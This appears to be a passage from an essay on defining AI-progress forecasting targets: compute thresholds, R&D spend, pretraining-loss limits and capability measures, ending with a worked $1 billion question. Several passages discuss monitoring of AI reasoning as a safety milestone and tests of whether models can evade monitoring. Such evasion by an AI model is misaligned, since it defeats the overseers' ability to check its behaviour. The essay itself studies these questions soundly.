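RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a current example of a FLOP target. Forecasters estimate the chance that a U.S. developer, and separately a non-U.S. developer, will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. When the question opened in September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was Grok 4's, at half that amount.

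A run's FLOP count doesn't change when chip rental prices do, so forecasters don't have to agree on a price. The question's rules also handle late information well. If a developer releases a model without revealing its compute, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate and then resolve the question as of the model's release date. If new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold, they void the question.

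The rules don't mention stages of training. If a developer announces that it pretrained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI adds reinforcement learning and estimates 1.2 × 10^27, the developer's figure takes precedence even though it leaves out part of the training. The administrators will also accept an Epoch AI estimate with any confidence label, even "Speculative". When a developer doesn't report utilisation, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models of the same period.

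The deadline applies to the model's publication date, so a model that its developer uses only internally may not count. Anthropic's postponed run would be well over the threshold if Nesov's guess is right, but the model might not be published in time. If pretraining starts in January 2027 and lasts three or four months, Anthropic would have only a few weeks left for post-training, testing and release.

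The threshold is also only loosely related to a billion-dollar run. At the rates used earlier, 10^27 FLOP of pretraining costs $1.4 billion, but the same amount of compute costs $3.5 billion if half of it is RL.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Any fixed compute threshold captures more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, looked at thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. They forecast that a steady 14 to 16 models a year would use compute within a factor of ten of that run. They were responding to the growing number of large models, rather than to how RL and reused base models had made it harder to define a single run.

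A relative threshold suits a forecast of how many developers will keep up with the leader. It doesn't measure growth, because the same models would qualify if every run doubled in size. It also depends on the size of the largest run, which may be the one outsiders know least about. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model must use at least 5 × 10^25 to come within a factor of ten. Anthropic's Opus 4.x models qualify under Nesov's estimate of 7 × 10^25. If a developer then revealed a run of 1.5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, and models of similar size to Opus 4.x would no longer qualify.

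### The value of the hardware

Manifold's question about a $100 billion cluster before 2029 tests a claim from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He estimated that the largest training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028. The market resolves "yes" if the depreciated value of the hardware training one model ever passes $100 billion. It counts computers, buildings, cooling and networking, but not power plants. A July 2025 copy of the page showed an 83% chance.

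The computers must be networked and training one model, but they do not have to synchronise at every step. Several sites can therefore count together even if they merge their copies of the model only occasionally, as in DiLoCo. Forecasters also do not have to decide when a run ends, because the hardware only has to pass the threshold once. Overhead photographs give outsiders a better starting point for estimating the hardware than they have for estimating chip-hours. The threshold is roughly three to four and a half times the estimated capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

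The hard part is showing that all this hardware is training one model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether some of the chips are instead running experiments or serving customers, and it is unclear under the rules whether chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning count toward training.

"Reasonable" depreciation is also open to interpretation. At the rate Cottier and colleagues used, a developer with year-old hardware would have had to spend $138 billion. Writing the hardware off evenly over five years would lower that figure to $125 billion.

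At Cottier and colleagues' rate, a 90-day run on $100 billion of hardware would use up about $8 billion of its value. Reading "a $100 billion cluster" as "a $100 billion run" would therefore overstate the run's cost by a factor of about twelve.

### A year of R&D compute

Of these measures, a developer's yearly R&D compute most directly addresses the change in practice. Denain and Wu used it for their comparison, and Anthropic's proposed disclosures would help outsiders track it. A forecaster might ask whether any developer will spend $20 billion on R&D compute in 2027. The answer wouldn't depend on which stages count as part of a run, how many models share a base model, or where the chips are.

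No public series tracks exactly this quantity. The closest is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It counts the chips each developer uses, whether or not the developer owns them. That matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, and for Google DeepMind, which can use only part of Google's.

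The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip-hour, $20 billion buys 10 billion chip-hours, or about 1.14 million H100-equivalents running for a year.

However, the series combines compute for research, training and serving customers. A forecaster who wants R&D alone has to guess its share, which can change quickly. If that share fell from about three-quarters to half, as OpenAI's did, a developer with two million H100-equivalents would have one million for R&D instead of 1.5 million. Epoch AI also calls many of its estimates substantially uncertain, especially those for Google DeepMind and Meta. Total compute spending would be an easier target for a company that publishes its accounts,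 but it would also include the cost of serving customers.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Researchers measured pretraining loss long before anyone proposed it as a shared limit. Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because software can store predictable text in fewer bits. If a model gives the next token probability p, an ideal compressor needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

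He expects further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which, when log-perplexity, or loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range is almost exactly one bit per token, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to a probability of 47%. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about five months after that model and pass 0.68 a little over a month later.

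Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that OpenAI staff soon described this as less than a specific proposal.

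Using loss as the forecast target avoids several problems with the dollar milestone. It requires no chip price, and released models that differ only in post-training share a single loss value. A forecaster could ask when a developer will first report a loss below 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

### What critics say about loss

Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out RL. This makes it an awkward replacement for the dollar milestone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a limit could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier post-training, which might be less safe.

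Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that developers' base models could already be good enough for post-training alone to turn them into an AI that replaces human researchers. If so, a forecaster waiting for a model to reach a particular loss could miss the most important change.

They also think companies could game the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the average loss would be infinite and the model would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but might find it harder to judge a developer that trained its model to predict several tokens at once or changed how it split text into tokens.

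That last change can distort comparisons even when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one developer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 320, its loss is 0.625, which is below Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all developers.

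In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise perplexity while hardly damaging the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game. The risk of gaming is smaller for a forecast than for a limit, because a developer has less reason to manipulate a number that doesn't restrict it. If developers adopted a limit, the date they crossed it would depend on when they decided the safety condition was met, as well as on how fast their methods improved.

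According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledged four difficulties with loss: developers' figures are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to tests that would tell a developer what to do, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't keep falling in a straight line to zero.

It is also unclear what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

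Even so, Larsen and colleagues thought the proposal would do more good than harm. Their other main worry was that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended. Kaplan supports sharing loss data but prefers a combination of measures, which Faisal describes as a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

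### Capability scores and task lengths

Capability targets leave out spending. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons, and used that to predict the score. The main forecasts used release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict benchmark score, so they didn't require knowing the compute behind any future model.

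Forecasting from a model's release date is convenient when developers keep their compute secret. But a release date doesn't cause a model to improve, so such a forecast assumes that the forces behind past progress will continue. If developers agreed to train less, the forecaster would have to adjust for that separately.

METR's time horizon is a more intuitive target. It measures the length of tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Forecasters can also require greater reliability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used an 80% success rate when forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all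 its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The level forecasters chose greatly affected their dates. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A dollar milestone has the same weakness, since forecasters must choose between $1 billion and $10 billion, but its units stay the same size. On a capability index, a ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down.

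### Compute in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project still uses compute in its forecasts, but its milestones are abilities rather than the price of a training run. Its AI Futures Model relies on "effective compute", which usually means training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. If a developer uses five times as much training compute and its methods become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 30-fold. Another developer could get the same increase by using 30 times as much compute with its old methods, which would cost 30 times as much if chip prices and utilisation stayed the same.

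The forecasters have to decide how much effective compute each milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that they originally used METR's time horizon for this, but were unsure which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. In August 2026 they added a company's revenue and its "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up its software engineers) as alternatives.

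The team prefers uplift, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast (an uplift of 1.5) and the doubling time is six months, they will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The team switched to uplift because of weaknesses in the time horizon, so the switch isn't evidence that changes in training runs led them to abandon a dollar milestone.

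By November the group was forecasting a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods:

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
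| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 |

These dates span well over a year, so forecasts based on capability still depend on how the milestone is defined. Capability-based models can also be badly wrong. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group takes METR's report to imply a speedup that large.

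### A worked question

A hypothetical developer spends $20 billion a year on R&D compute, including $2 billion on final training runs. Its largest model costs $500 million for pretraining and $300 million for RL before release. Later versions from the same base cost another $400 million. Whether this developer has done a $1 billion run depends on how the milestone is worded, because the model cost $800 million up to release and $1.2 billion with the later versions included.

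| What the question counts | Cost | At least $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the largest model | $500 million | No |
| Pretraining and RL up to the first release | $800 million | No |
| The whole line of models from that base | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| All final training runs in the year | $2 billion | Yes |
| All R&D compute in the year | $20 billion | Yes, 20 times over |

The other measures might give a different result. At the rates used earlier, with 40% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in RL, the released model takes about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the later versions add only RL, the whole line takes 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer passes $1 billion but reaches less than half the threshold in RAND's question.

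A well-written question has to settle at least five things:

| Item | Possible rules | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Pretraining only, or RL as well | $500 million or $800 million |
| Variants | Each version separately, or all versions from one base | $800 million or $1.2 billion |
| Cut-off date | The end of 2027, or a later date | $950 million if only $150 million of the later work is done by then, and $1.2 billion once it is finished |
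| Price basis | $2 per chip-hour, the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, or amortised cost | For the first release, $800 million, $1.1 billion or roughly $400 million |
| Source of resolution | The developer's own figure, or an outside estimate | A precise figure, or anything from about $270 million to $2.4 billion if the estimate is good to within a factor of three |

The price basis is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. It changes the answer for the first release from no to yes in this case, as counting the later versions does.

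One possible question is "Will any developer use at least $1 billion of computing to train one model by 31 December 2027?" The organisers would count pretraining and post-training up to the model's first release or first routine internal use, and price every H100-equivalent hour at $2. They would treat a later version as a separate model and count only the work done since the previous one. They would use the developer's published chip-hours or, failing that, Epoch AI's central estimate, and would annul the question if neither appeared by the end of June 2028.

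Under these rules, the example developer falls short, at $800 million. With the price fixed at $2 per chip-hour, the question becomes whether someone will use 500 million chip-hours on one model. That makes it easier to resolve, but the answer no longer shows what the developer paid.
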